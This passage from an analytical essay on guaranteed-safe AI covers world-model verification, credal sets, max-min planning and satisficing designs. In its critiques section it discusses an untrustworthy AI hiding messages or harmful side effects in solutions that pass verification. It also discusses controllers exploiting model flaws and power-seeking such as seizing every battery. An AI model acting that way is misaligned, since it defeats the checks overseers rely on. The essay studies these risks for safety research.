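Much of the rest of Dickson's argument concerns biology, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested using their approach to screen DNA synthesis. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating several years of activity in a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The measurements needed to start a whole-body simulation don't exist either. Researchers at Google needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

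Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications before AI itself became dangerous. His last objection was that a buyer given a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of them. Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that he liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed substantially too much for it.

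Some people replied that Dickson had attacked the wrong target. A commenter under his essay thought it was a somewhat reasonable, if uncharitable, answer to the boldest claims of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had written an earlier paper on provably safe AI. But the commenter said it ignored what was different about the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson had also written that proponents expected to guarantee failure rates of 0%, and Martinez Suñe answered that the limit on the probability of harm can be above zero. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because a proof that harm has a probability below 1% in the model still applies only to the model.

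Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, responded to that objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that no model matches the world exactly, but argued that it doesn't have to. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without anyone knowing the exact temperature. The model must allow for everything that could really happen, but it can also allow for much that couldn't. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, and runtime monitoring provides a second safeguard.

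Ammann applied this to Dickson's virus. She argued that checking every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in, is enough to guarantee that it can't infect people. This doesn't require simulating a body. The test is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This makes the problem much smaller, but it still relies on the assumption Dickson was worried about, that someone has listed every way the DNA could do harm. The test is safe only if those pairs cover all of them, and Dickson had already named another, in which someone inserts the sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

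Ammann also limited the claim to fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains. She considered the approach unsuitable for chatbots or anything else that depends on what particular people do. A commenter on her post noted that she had said the approach was meant for AI systems capable enough to exploit human psychology, and asked how anyone would build a model that allows for everything a person might do. Another critic in that discussion called it "risible" to claim that models could be both certain to include the truth and precise enough to be useful, and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The point about monitoring is weak, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor is there to detect when the model is wrong.

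Both sides have been partly right about whether AI would help in time. When Ammann wrote, the success rate of AI systems on a standard set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and ARIA's pivot in 2025 was partly a response to further rapid progress. Dickson had expected progress on proofs but had doubts about models and specifications. The studies of AI-written code suggest that faithful specifications are still the harder part, even for small programming tasks.

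Critics worried that a clever AI could hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes verification. In a reply that bears directly on satisficing, Ammann proposed also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so it would have at most one bit of influence. A weaker version limits the AI's freedom to choose among acceptable solutions.

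Thousands of policies may be acceptable for a grid controller. Requiring the one with the highest score, with a fixed rule for ties, would stop an untrustworthy AI from choosing among them, but it would also select the policy most likely to exploit an error in the model. Requiring only a minimum score would reduce that risk, but the AI could then steer the outcome if it were free to pick any policy that qualified. Choosing at random among the qualifying policies, in a way the AI can't influence, would reduce both risks, provided that the AI didn't supply the candidates itself.

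### Whether a stronger search finds more gaps

Most of the bugs in verified software would do the same damage no matter how hard anyone had optimized. Verdi's server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces, whether or not its developers were trying to build the fastest server possible. To show that optimization increases the damage, an experiment needs a system that searches for a high score in a flawed model.

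In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a video game. The controller practised only inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game, and was scored on how many time steps it survived. When this model had little randomness, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of a player that moved at random. In some runs, it found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. A controller trained with more randomness in the model did no worse in the game, surviving an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

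So optimization inside a flawed model can produce a controller that is useless in reality. But Ha and Schmidhuber varied the randomness of the model, not the strength of the search, so their figures don't show whether the gap grows as the search gets stronger. An imperfect model also doesn't always lead to failure. The planner in the Dream-MPC experiment received about as much reward as its model predicted, and Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. Its engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, with no proven limit on the error, and the robot still beat most human players.

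Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did vary the strength of the search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), though for language models. A large model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models learned to imitate its scores. In one version of the experiment, a language model wrote n answers to a question and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose more slowly and could eventually fall. The gain in the large model's score roughly followed this formula:

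gain = d(α − βd)

The distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the small model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point a stronger search makes the real result worse. This is the clearest evidence that the gap can grow with optimization, but it concerns errors in the measure of success, and no verifier removed unsafe answers first.

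The evidence for verified systems is less direct. Csmith's programs combined features of C in unusual ways that ordinary test suites missed, and they exposed errors in every commercial compiler tested within a few hours. An optimizer that behaves unusually could also trigger such errors. But years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong code from CompCert's verified middle end, as expected from the redundancy argument where the assumptions hold.

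Fonseca and colleagues came closest to searching against a real verifier. After finding the gap in IronFleet's specification, they built a tool that disables random pieces of code and checks whether the result still passes verification. For three functions, it took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against duplicates without failing verification. If each attempt at the second function has a 1 in 377 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 93% chance of finding the gap.

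It helped that the tool's authors already knew which functions to target, but the tool had no score to guide it. Checking for duplicates takes a server time and memory, so a search for the fastest program that still passes verification would have favored programs without the check.

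## Guarantees over a set of world models

The redundancy argument works only if the true dynamics are in M, the set of world models that the verifier takes into account, but nobody has to know which model in M is right or how likely each one is. A developer who doubts a model can therefore add alternatives to M and require the controller to be safe in all of them.

### Uncertainty without agreed probabilities

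Suppose one engineer thinks a new type of transformer fails on 1 day in 10,000, another thinks it fails on 1 day in 1,000, and there are no records to settle the matter. A Bayesian modeller takes a weighted average of the two views. A credal set includes every failure rate between the two figures, without weighting them. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. Levi named credal sets, and Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them, according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026).

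*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) uses the example of a robot whose attempts to move to the next point succeed with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the robot starts at the first of three points and tries to move twice. Setting each probability to one end of its range gives four combinations, two of which produce the same distribution over final positions. The three distinct distributions are the corners of a triangle, and the credal set is the whole triangle. The chance of reaching the third point ranges from 36% to 81%. An expected score is a weighted average, so its lowest value over the triangle is always at a corner, and a program can find the worst case by checking only the three corners.

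The Open Agency Architecture depends on this way of representing ignorance. In the comments under the original post, davidad (Dalrymple) wrote that he used to share the objection that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but had come to think that good enough models were possible, though probably only if they accounted explicitly for Knightian uncertainty. Kolly and Segerie explain that the world model would contain competing scientific theories, and a set lets modellers include them all without deciding how much to believe each one. They compare this with finance, where a standard formula prices options in normal times, but analysts also have to allow for a crash to which nobody can assign a probability.

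Both posts call the world model infra-Bayesian. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning and decision-making that builds on credal sets. davidad mostly wanted the credal sets. He decided against using the theory's most ambitious branch, infra-Bayesian physicalism, because he expected policies based on it to fail conservative safety requirements.

### The max-min rule

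A set of models gives each policy a range of expected scores instead of a single one, so a developer needs a rule for comparing ranges. The usual rule is to judge each policy by the bottom of its range and take the policy whose bottom is highest:

choose π to maximize the minimum, over all m in M, of the expected score of π in m

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines the expected value of a quantity under an imprecise belief (a set of probability distributions) as the lowest expected value it has under any distribution in the set.

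The robot could also have a second way of moving, which succeeds with a probability of exactly 0.7. A planner that uses the midpoint of the first way's uncertain range, 0.75, chooses the first way. A planner that follows the max-min rule uses the lower bound, 0.6, and chooses the second way, which guarantees a 49% chance of reaching the third point in two moves instead of 36%.

The rule is like a game in which the developer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, then picks the model in which that policy does worst. In the Open Agency Architecture, the verified simulator fills nature's role during training by supplying the pessimized runs. The safety check is also a worst-case requirement, since ψ(π, m) ≤ ε must hold for every m in M. A developer can therefore use M for the safety check alone and maximize the score in a single best-guess model, or use M for both the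 check and the score.

### Computing the worst case step by step

A robust Markov decision process is a Markov decision process in which each state and action comes with a set of possible transition probabilities. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to solve one by working backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the best guaranteed score from state s at step t, let r(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a, and let P(s, a) be the set of transition probabilities p. Then:

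V(s, t) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′) V(s′, t + 1) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the robot, the value after the last move is 1 at the third point and 0 elsewhere. With one move left, the guaranteed value at the second point is 0.7, the larger of 0.6 and 0.7. With two moves left, the value at the first point is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. To check a fixed policy's safety instead, the verifier replaces the score with the probability of a violation and takes the maximum over p at each step.

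This method works only if nature's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choices at other steps. This condition, called rectangularity, can make the result much too pessimistic.

Imagine that a power line has to run for ten hours, five of them dry and five wet, and that a single fault counts as a violation. Maintenance records show that the hourly fault probabilities for dry and wet weather add up to 2%, but not how the total is divided. If the probability in a dry hour is θ, it is 0.02 − θ in a wet hour, with θ somewhere between 0 and 0.02. For any given θ, the probability of at least one fault is:

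1 − (1 − θ)⁵ × (0.98 + θ)⁵

The total risk is highest when θ is 0 or 0.02, where it equals 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With an equal split it is 9.56%, so the uncertainty about θ hardly matters. But under rectangularity, θ may change every hour. In the worst case it is 0.02 in each dry hour and 0 in each wet hour, so every hour has a 2% risk and the total is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If ε is 10%, the same controller passes when θ is fixed across hours but fails when θ can change hourly.

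The higher figure is still a valid upper bound, since the fresh choices of θ include every case in which θ stays the same. It may be the right figure when conditions change from hour to hour or when an attacker chooses them. For a fixed physical constant it is far too high, and the overestimate can grow as more steps share the same unknown.

Avoiding rectangularity takes a lot of computation. A verifier can try many values of θ when θ is a single unknown number, but this quickly becomes impractical when θ contains dozens of unknown numbers. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

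They also found that the max-min rule sometimes requires a random choice. Suppose one of two roads is closed, and which one may depend on the driver's policy but not on the outcome of any coin toss. A driver who always takes the same road has a worst-case chance of zero of getting through, and tossing a fair coin raises that to one half. Randomizing here is a way of maximizing, since the coin toss gives the highest guaranteed score.

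### The 1,000 policies again

In the earlier example, 1,000 policies for running a power grid passed verification with ε = 1%, and the five with the highest scores overloaded lines that stayed cool in the model but overheated in reality. Suppose we add one model to M in which overloaded lines overheat. The five policies violate the specification 50% of the time in that model, so they fail verification. The other 995 still pass, and the developer can safely deploy the best of them.

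The new model can rule out the five policies even if it is inaccurate. If it gave them a violation probability of 5% instead of the true 50%, they would still exceed the 1% limit. It can also rule them out if it is unlikely, because the verifier rejects any policy that exceeds the limit under even one model in the set. A Bayesian developer would average over the models instead. If the new model had a weight of 1% and the five policies had a risk of 0.5% under the other models, their average risk would be 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50%, just under 1%, and all five would pass.

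Using a set of models makes no difference if every model in M has lines that stay cool. The developer might have included hundreds of variations in storms, fuel prices and household demand, but they all share the error about line temperature, so the same five policies score highest. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that infra-Bayesianism helps with known unknowns that are hard to assign probabilities to, but doesn't solve the problem of facts nobody has thought of.

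davidad expected few such gaps in basic science. He thought modellers would mostly consolidate what scientists already know, with some patching of holes where an AI could work out that the real dynamics must differ from the best theory. In his design, the formal world model is also the only source of information for the policy search. This makes it harder for the search to exploit an unmodelled flaw on purpose, but not by accident.

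### How wide the set should be

M could easily include the true world model if it included almost every model, but then no useful controller would pass. If M includes a model in which storms are so frequent that even the most careful controller breaks the specification more than 1% of the time, the verifier rejects every controller. ARIA's sample specification avoids part of this problem because it doesn't count harm that the storms would have caused anyway, but a useful controller might still fail.

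The set of world models doesn't have to contain reality exactly. Kolly and Segerie ask for a set large enough that reality is not too far from it, which fits the bound ε + δ(π), where δ(π) is the gap between reality and the nearest model. Adding models can shrink that gap, but it can also raise the worst-case risk of every policy. Extra models help most where the candidate policies differ, as they do on overloaded lines, and do the most harm where all the policies are equally exposed, as they are to storms.

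A discussion under Kolly and Segerie's post shows how hard this is for software. A commenter asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day, a security flaw that a program's makers don't yet know about. As an alternative, they considered a deliberately crude model that treats anything out of the ordinary as a possible attack. Training would then penalize the AI whenever the model couldn't confidently rule out an attack. This would be safe without a list of flaws, but it might also block most of what people want software to do. The commenter also doubted that a fully verified codebase could compete with an ordinary one.

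A later reviewer of the Kolly and Segerie post had similar doubts about physical systems. The reviewer found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and considered a factory close to the minimum that a useful AI should be able to manage. This objection applies less to Ammann's narrower proposals for power grids and supply chains, because engineers in those fields already know many of the relevant limits.

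### The hope for a milder kind of optimization

The commenter under davidad's post who asked for a toy example of milder optimization had in mind an AI tasked with putting two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells but not the molecules, with no other large-scale effect. People would build a detailed world model and interpret it conservatively, as a convex set of models that hopefully contains something close to reality. The AI's policy would have to succeed with high probability in every model in the set.

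The commenter on davidad's page hoped that for any plan with a hidden harmful effect, some model in the set would make the effect visible, and the plan would fail. The commenter also hoped the models would keep enough ordinary probability that a policy wouldn't have to prepare for absurdly unlikely events, such as every molecule in a room moving the same way. Perhaps only moderate policies would then pass. The commenter thought that most of the difficulty was in finding sets with both properties, and noted that searching for such a policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

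There is some reason to expect this effect. A strange plan usually depends on parts of the world where the models disagree, so its worst case is bad. A plan that keeps every line below its rated load has much the same result in all the models. The max-min rule will therefore often favour familiar behaviour, even though it doesn't explicitly reward familiarity.

Planning for the worst case isn't always moderate, because a wide set of world models penalizes dependence on uncertain facts, not large effects. Chess programs assume the strongest reply to every move, and they don't play moderately. If a power grid controller's set includes a model with a month of continuous storms, the controller can raise its guaranteed score by taking control of every battery in the country. Only the specification, or models in which such a takeover ends badly, would prevent this.

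A demonstration would help settle the matter. Kolly and Segerie's roadmap included a toy infra-Bayesian version of the video game Super Mario for 2023. In a review about two years later, one of the two wrote that nobody had published one and that the lack of prototypes was their main concern about recommending such plans to policymakers. Another commenter, who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year, said that neither of them could guess what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario meant. Someone later added that ARIA had issued a new funding call for trying the gatekeeper approach in a video game.

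### Letting the evidence choose the set

A set of world models written by hand contains only the possibilities its writers thought of. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that builds its own set. The agent starts with a very large class of world models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. At every step, it selects models from the highest weight down until their total weight passes a threshold, such as 99%, and follows the max-min rule over those models. Raising the threshold makes the agent more pessimistic.

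Pessimism can protect against overloaded lines even if nobody suspects that they are dangerous. If no one has ever overloaded a line, a model in which the first overload permanently reduces the reward to zero fits the data as well as a model in which overloading has no effect. If the threshold is high enough, the pessimistic model stays in the set and the agent avoids overloading. The same reasoning applies to any other event that has never happened, provided that the class contains a simple enough model in which that event is disastrous. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability not cause an unprecedented event.

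An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor, who can be a person or a trusted policy. Its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. However, the agent requires far too much computation to run, and the proof requires the true environment to be in the class. The agent also can't distinguish useful novelty, such as a new way of scheduling heat pumps, from harmful novelty, such as a new way of causing a blackout.

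Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use Bayesian weights to bound the probability that an action breaks a safety specification. They search for a plausible hypothesis that predicts a high probability of harm. When the observations are independent, they choose the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that hypothesis predicts.

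When each observation can depend on earlier ones, as it does for a controller, a similar bound rests on a general fact about Bayesian learning. With probability at least 1 − η, the following holds at every step:

weight of the true hypothesis ≥ η × its prior weight

If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, a developer who accepts a 5% chance of error can assume that its weight never falls below 1 in 20,000. The developer can therefore keep every hypothesis above that floor and reject an action if any of them predicts too much harm. A hypothesis that overloaded lines overheat would stay in the set as long as no data contradicted it, and the check would block overloads.

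The developer needs a lower limit on the prior weight given to the true hypothesis, but doesn't need to know which hypothesis that is. If the true hypothesis was left out, its weight is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A small prior weight lowers the floor, which lets in more far-fetched hypotheses, and each of these can block useful actions. The weights are also hard to calculate for any realistic class of hypotheses, and Bengio and colleagues present practical safeguards as an open problem.

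Infra-Bayesian researchers have also studied whether an agent can learn which credal set describes its environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* considers a collection of hypotheses, each with its own sets of possible outcomes. The environment can behave in any way the true hypothesis allows, including adversarially. The paper measures the learner's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. If several hypotheses are true of the environment, a learner with low regret earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees.

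That would ease the trade-off over width, since a developer could start with a wide collection and let experience narrow it. However, a learner with low regret can still make some serious mistakes early on, as long as their average effect becomes negligible over time. A grid controller that learned about overheating by burning out a few lines could satisfy the theorem and still violate the safety specification. Cohen and Hutter's mentor is meant to prevent this kind of experiment.

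*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) brings the theory closer to working agents. Its agents' beliefs pair each probabilistic part with an offset, a number added to the expected score. In infra-Bayesian theory, the offset records what a policy would have earned in situations that later observations have ruled out. Without it, a worst-case planner can come to prefer a different plan partway through, because the model that was worst at the start may no longer be worst. The advantage reported in the title is in worst-case robustness, which max-min planning is meant to improve, so it doesn't show how much ordinary performance the agents give up.

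### Worst-case planning compared with soft optimization

Quantilizing and other soft methods address model exploitation by limiting the search instead of widening the set of models. *Thinking about maximization and corrigibility* lists several reasons why maximizing can turn out well, and two of them match these two approaches. The search may be too limited to find options that break the model, as with a quantilizer. Or something may keep adjusting the measure of success to withstand the search, which is roughly what happens when the max-min rule evaluates each policy under the model where it does worst.

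Max-min planning needs a set of world models that includes one close to reality, but it does not need a record of safe behaviour. Quantilizing does need such a record, in the form of a base distribution whose actions seldom cause harm, but it works even if nobody knows where the model is wrong. For example, if grid operators overload a line in 1 of every 10,000 shifts, a draw from the top tenth of their behaviour does so in at most 1 of every 1,000, even if nobody knows that overloads are dangerous.

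For storms, a set of world models has the advantage over a quantilizer. If the model underestimates storms, a quantilizer is as exposed to them as the operators it imitates, whereas testing against a set that includes frequent storms will reveal the risk before deployment. A quantilizer also needs a trusted base distribution, which may not exist. Nobody has a long record of coordinating millions of electric vehicles and heat pumps on the British grid, so there may be little safe behaviour to sample from, but engineers can still write down what might go wrong.

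A base distribution can also define a credal set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that this happens in research on smoothed adversaries, which may choose any distribution that makes no event more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed base distribution. If the base probability of a line fault is 0.1% and σ is 0.1, the worst-case probability is 1%. A quantilizer obeys the same kind of cap, with q in place of σ, but its cap applies to the controller's behaviour rather than the world's.

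The restriction makes learning far easier than against an unlimited opponent. In that research the learner knows the credal set, while the robust-bandit paper studies learners that have to discover it. Like the multiplier in *SPoRt*, the cap can't add an event that has zero probability under the base distribution. If engineers built that distribution from a model in which overloaded lines never overheat, every distribution in the set would share that error.

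## Performance bars instead of maximization

A performance bar limits a search and requires neither extra world models nor a trusted base distribution. The developer decides how much task success is enough and accepts a policy that achieves it. Dalrymple's proposals include several such limits, but most concern safety, and the search still maximizes performance.

### What Dalrymple's proposals ask for

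The Open Agency Architecture scores possible futures on a set of features, each running from minus infinity to a maximum of 0, which means that the future fully satisfies what the stakeholders asked for. If one feature is the absence of blackouts, a controller that prevents them with a modest reserve of power scores 0, and so does one that keeps ten times as much in reserve.

According to Kolly and Segerie, most requirements are prohibitions, for example against raising anyone's probability of dying, and only some describe the job the system is meant to do. In an answer under his post, davidad wrote that he wanted a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and also ensure a "baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. Positive requirements like this matter because, as he wrote in another discussion,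 the approach is most likely to fail by producing a system that does nothing.

These requirements are bars, but the policy search and the Pareto-optimal bargaining step still maximize. If many policies were certain to score 0, the upper limit, on everything, and stakeholders cared about nothing else, Pareto-optimality couldn't be used to choose between them. In an uncertain world, though, no policy is certain to score 0. Suppose a blackout scores −1. A policy with a 1% chance of a blackout has an expected score of −0.01, and one with a 0.1% chance has −0.001. A maximizer would choose the second, and would choose a policy with a 0.01% chance over both if one were available, so the upper limit of 0 never stops the search.

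Dalrymple dealt with this problem in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). The post doesn't mention satisficing or quantilizing. It recommends giving the system a task so limited that a search can feasibly find the plan with the highest possible score. Dalrymple therefore keeps the maximizer and changes what it maximizes:

- The measure of success has an upper and a lower limit, or simply records whether a catastrophe happened.
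- It covers the whole course of events, including the system's actions, because a score for the final state alone would let the ends justify the means.
- The probability of success counts only up to a reasonable level, such as 98%, because a system can always make success a little more likely by gaining power.
- The score falls as events diverge from the status quo, in which no powerful AI system acts.

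The last item could backfire, since a controller could reduce the divergence by taking control of irrelevant things and keeping them on their expected course. Dalrymple's remedy is a world model that is largely agnostic about what people will do. The controller then has to limit the divergence in the worst case, and he expects the most effective way to do that is to leave people alone. A commenter pointed out that any useful action has butterfly effects, and asked how a definition of divergence could allow those but rule out propaganda. Another reader replied but admitted that the reply didn't directly answer the question.

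The 98% limit is effectively a performance bar, since a plan that succeeds 98% of the time earns as much for success as one that never fails. The part on training policies in Dalrymple's revised ARIA thesis of 2024 has no such bar. It calls for high performance without giving a level at which to stop. A developer could still build a bar from other parts of the thesis. The gatekeeper includes a quantitative specification of task success as well as one of safety, and a suitable application should already have some controller, however costly or approximate, to compare the new one with. Matching that controller would be an obvious bar, although Dalrymple includes the comparison to measure the new controller's performance, not to limit it.

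### Four designs

A developer could design a controller to seek "good enough" performance in at least four ways. In the table, S(π) is policy π's expected score in the model, b is the bar, and ψ(π) is the policy's highest violation probability across the models in M. All four designs first discard the policies that fail the safety check.

| Design | Rule | What it still maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | Try policies in some order and return the first with S(π) ≥ b | Nothing, unless the search itself maximizes |
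| Safest above the bar | Minimize ψ(π) among policies with S(π) ≥ b | Safety, as the model measures it |
| Capped score | Maximize the smaller of S(π) and b | The score, up to b |
| Target | Find a policy with S(π) = b | Nothing, though the planner may have to compute the extremes |

The first design is satisficing in the ordinary sense. Whether it involves maximization depends on how the candidate policies are generated. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, defines a maximizer as an agent that gives a function to an optimization algorithm and takes the action it returns. The definition has to refer to the algorithm because any action maximizes some function. By this definition, a developer who checks a list of policies and stops at the first good one isn't maximizing, but one who runs reinforcement learning until the score reaches the bar is running a maximizer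 and stopping it early.

Picking the safest policy above the bar trades any spare performance for lower risk, but it also starts a new search for an extreme, and that search favours policies whose risk the model underestimates. Dalrymple and colleagues ruled out unbounded scores in safety specifications to relieve this pressure. davidad discusses a related danger, a system that locks the world into some least-harmful path. Once the risk is reasonably low (his example is one catastrophe per millennium), lock-in narrows the range of possible futures far more than safety requires. A grid controller, for instance, could probably cut the risk of blackouts a little further by dictating when every household may use its oven.

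The effect of capping a score depends on whether the cap applies to each outcome or to the probability of success. Suppose each reserve battery has an independent 90% chance of covering a shortage. One battery prevents a blackout with probability 90%, two with 99% and three with 99.9%. If a day scores 1 without a blackout and 0 otherwise, no day can score more than 1, but the expected score still rises with every battery. A controller that maximizes the expected score will keep adding batteries for as long as it can get them. If the cap applies to the probability of preventing a blackout and is set at 98%, two batteries already exceed it, so a third adds nothing to the score.

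The cap also gives plans with two, three or 300 batteries the same score, so the maximizer may return any of them. Dalrymple warned that the easiest plan to find might involve an unacceptable degree of power-seeking. His penalty for diverging from the status quo breaks the tie in favour of small plans, but it makes the search minimize a quantity again, this time the model's measure of divergence.

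### A bar applied to the 1,000 policies

Suppose the developer of the grid controller sets a bar that 200 of the 1,000 verified policies clear. The five that overload power lines have the highest scores, so they are among the 200. Which policy the developer ends up with depends on the search:

- A search that tries policies in order of increasing score returns one just above the bar, and never one of the five.
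- A search in random order returns one of the five with probability 5/200, or 2.5%.
- A training method that improves the policy in large jumps may skip over the bar and land on one of the five.
- A developer who finds the highest-scoring policy first and then confirms that it clears the bar always gets one of the five.

All of these searches return a policy that meets the bar, but the chance of deploying an exploiting policy ranges from 0 to 100%, so the bar alone doesn't limit that chance. Capping the score leaves the same 200 policies tied. Choosing whichever of the 200 looks safest in the model could rule out the five or select one of them. The five will look safest if overloading a few lines lets the controller keep more power stations in reserve, because overloaded lines stay cool in the model.

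Real training may not behave like the worst of these searches. If it starts from what grid operators do now and changes the policy in small steps, the first version to clear the bar will plausibly still resemble current practice. This may be the best reason to stop early, but the protection then comes from the starting point and the small steps, and the bar only determines how far training moves the policy from that starting point. The certificate can't confirm that the search worked this way, because it covers only the finished policy. To rely on a bar for safety, a developer would have to specify the search as carefully as the bar.

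### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators on SatisfIA developed the target design furthest. They doubted that anyone could write down an objective that would be safe to maximize, partly because people have never agreed on what is valuable. Even if such an objective existed, it might be too complicated for anyone to check that an AI followed it. The project began with reinforcement learning, but the learning algorithms caused additional problems. Heitzig then switched to planning in a known world model, partly because of the Open Agency Architecture. In spring 2024 about a dozen people were working on the project a few hours a week, and they described it as exploratory, with no clear conclusions.

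Their working rule forbids maximizing any function of the state or history of the world. It might still allow an agent to maximize something about its own policy, such as how random its choices are. The agent receives an aspiration, a constraint on the results, instead of a score to raise. In the simplest case, the expected total of some quantity should equal a given number. This is stricter than satisficing, because a maximizer can meet a target of "at least 5" but usually not one of "5 on average".

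Before acting, the planner works backwards through the model twice. It finds the highest and the lowest expected total that it could reach from each state, and also after each action in that state. These two numbers are the ends of a feasibility interval. It then repeats four steps:

1. Give every available action a target of its own. This is the current target if it lies within the action's interval, and otherwise the nearest end of that interval.
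2. Pick two actions, one with a target at or below the current target and one with a target at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
4. Take the action, observe the new state, and set the next target. It lies as far along the new state's interval as the action's target lay along the action's interval.

For example, a bus depot has two hours to charge its electric buses, and its controller should deliver 5 MWh on average. In the first hour, the controller can charge slowly, which delivers 1 MWh, or fast, which delivers 4. In the second hour, the local grid is equally likely to be quiet or busy. The controller can deliver 0, 2 or 4 MWh if the grid is quiet, but only 0 or 2 if it is busy.

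The second hour adds between 0 and 3 MWh on average, so the interval for slow charging is 1 to 4 MWh and the interval for fast charging is 4 to 7 MWh. The target of 5 lies within the fast-charging interval, so fast charging keeps it. Slow charging gets a target of 4, the closest value in its interval. Any mixture of the two would average less than 5, so the controller chooses fast charging with probability 1.

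Since 5 is a third of the way from 4 to 7, the next target is a third of the way along the new state's interval, which is 4/3 MWh if the grid is quiet and 2/3 MWh if it is busy. The controller can meet this target on average by delivering 2 MWh with probability 2/3 on a quiet grid or 1/3 on a busy one, and nothing otherwise. Over the two hours it delivers 4 or 6 MWh with equal probability, for an average of 5. A maximizer would deliver 6 or 8 MWh, for an average of 7.

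The expected total provably equals the target if the target lies within the starting interval and the model predicts the transitions correctly. The proof works backwards from the last step. Step 3 preserves the average because the planner chooses probabilities that preserve it. Step 4 preserves it because moving a target to the same relative position in another interval is a linear operation. In the depot, the two possible targets for the second hour average 1 MWh, which added to the 4 MWh already delivered gives an expected total of 5 MWh.

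The guarantee does little to establish safety, because a much cruder method provides it too. The depot's whole range is 1 to 7 MWh, so a controller could toss a weighted coin at the start, then maximize throughout with probability 2/3 and minimize throughout otherwise. The average would again be 5. The project gives the example of an AI tasked with restoring the pre-industrial average temperature, which could meet its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

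The four-step version usually avoids such extremes, but it can still produce them. If fast charging delivered 6 MWh instead of 4, its interval would be 6 to 9, and the target of 5 would fall in the gap between the two actions' intervals. The controller would then choose either action with equal probability. If it charged slowly, it would deliver as much as possible in the second hour, and if it charged fast, it would then deliver nothing. Computing the intervals from two moderate reference policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones can make this behavior less extreme.

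The planner also has some freedom in step 2. On a quiet grid, it could reach the same target by delivering 4 MWh with probability 1/3, which makes the total less predictable. Heitzig and his collaborators hoped to use this freedom for safety, by preferring pairs of actions that do well on general criteria such as how little they change the environment. Safety depends mostly on these criteria, because a planner can meet the target and still use dangerous policies. Suppose that, among the 1,000 policies, the five exploiting policies score 100 and the weakest policy scores 50. A developer who wants an average of 90 can deploy one of the five with probability 0.8 and the weakest policy with probability 0.2. This hits the target exactly, but the real risk of a violation is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1%, or 40.2%. A single policy that scores 90 would also hit the target without using any of the five.

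Some of the method transfers easily to guaranteed-safe AI. The planner needs only the kind of backward calculation already used to solve a robust Markov decision process, and the safety specification can stay the same. But a credal set makes an exact target impossible. If a robot's move succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, no planner can make that move's expected success rate 0.75 in every model. The target would have to become an interval, which the project treats as a later extension. SatisfIA also requires a hard-coded decision algorithm separate from the world model, which rules out using one large neural network as the policy, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept such a network if it passes verification.

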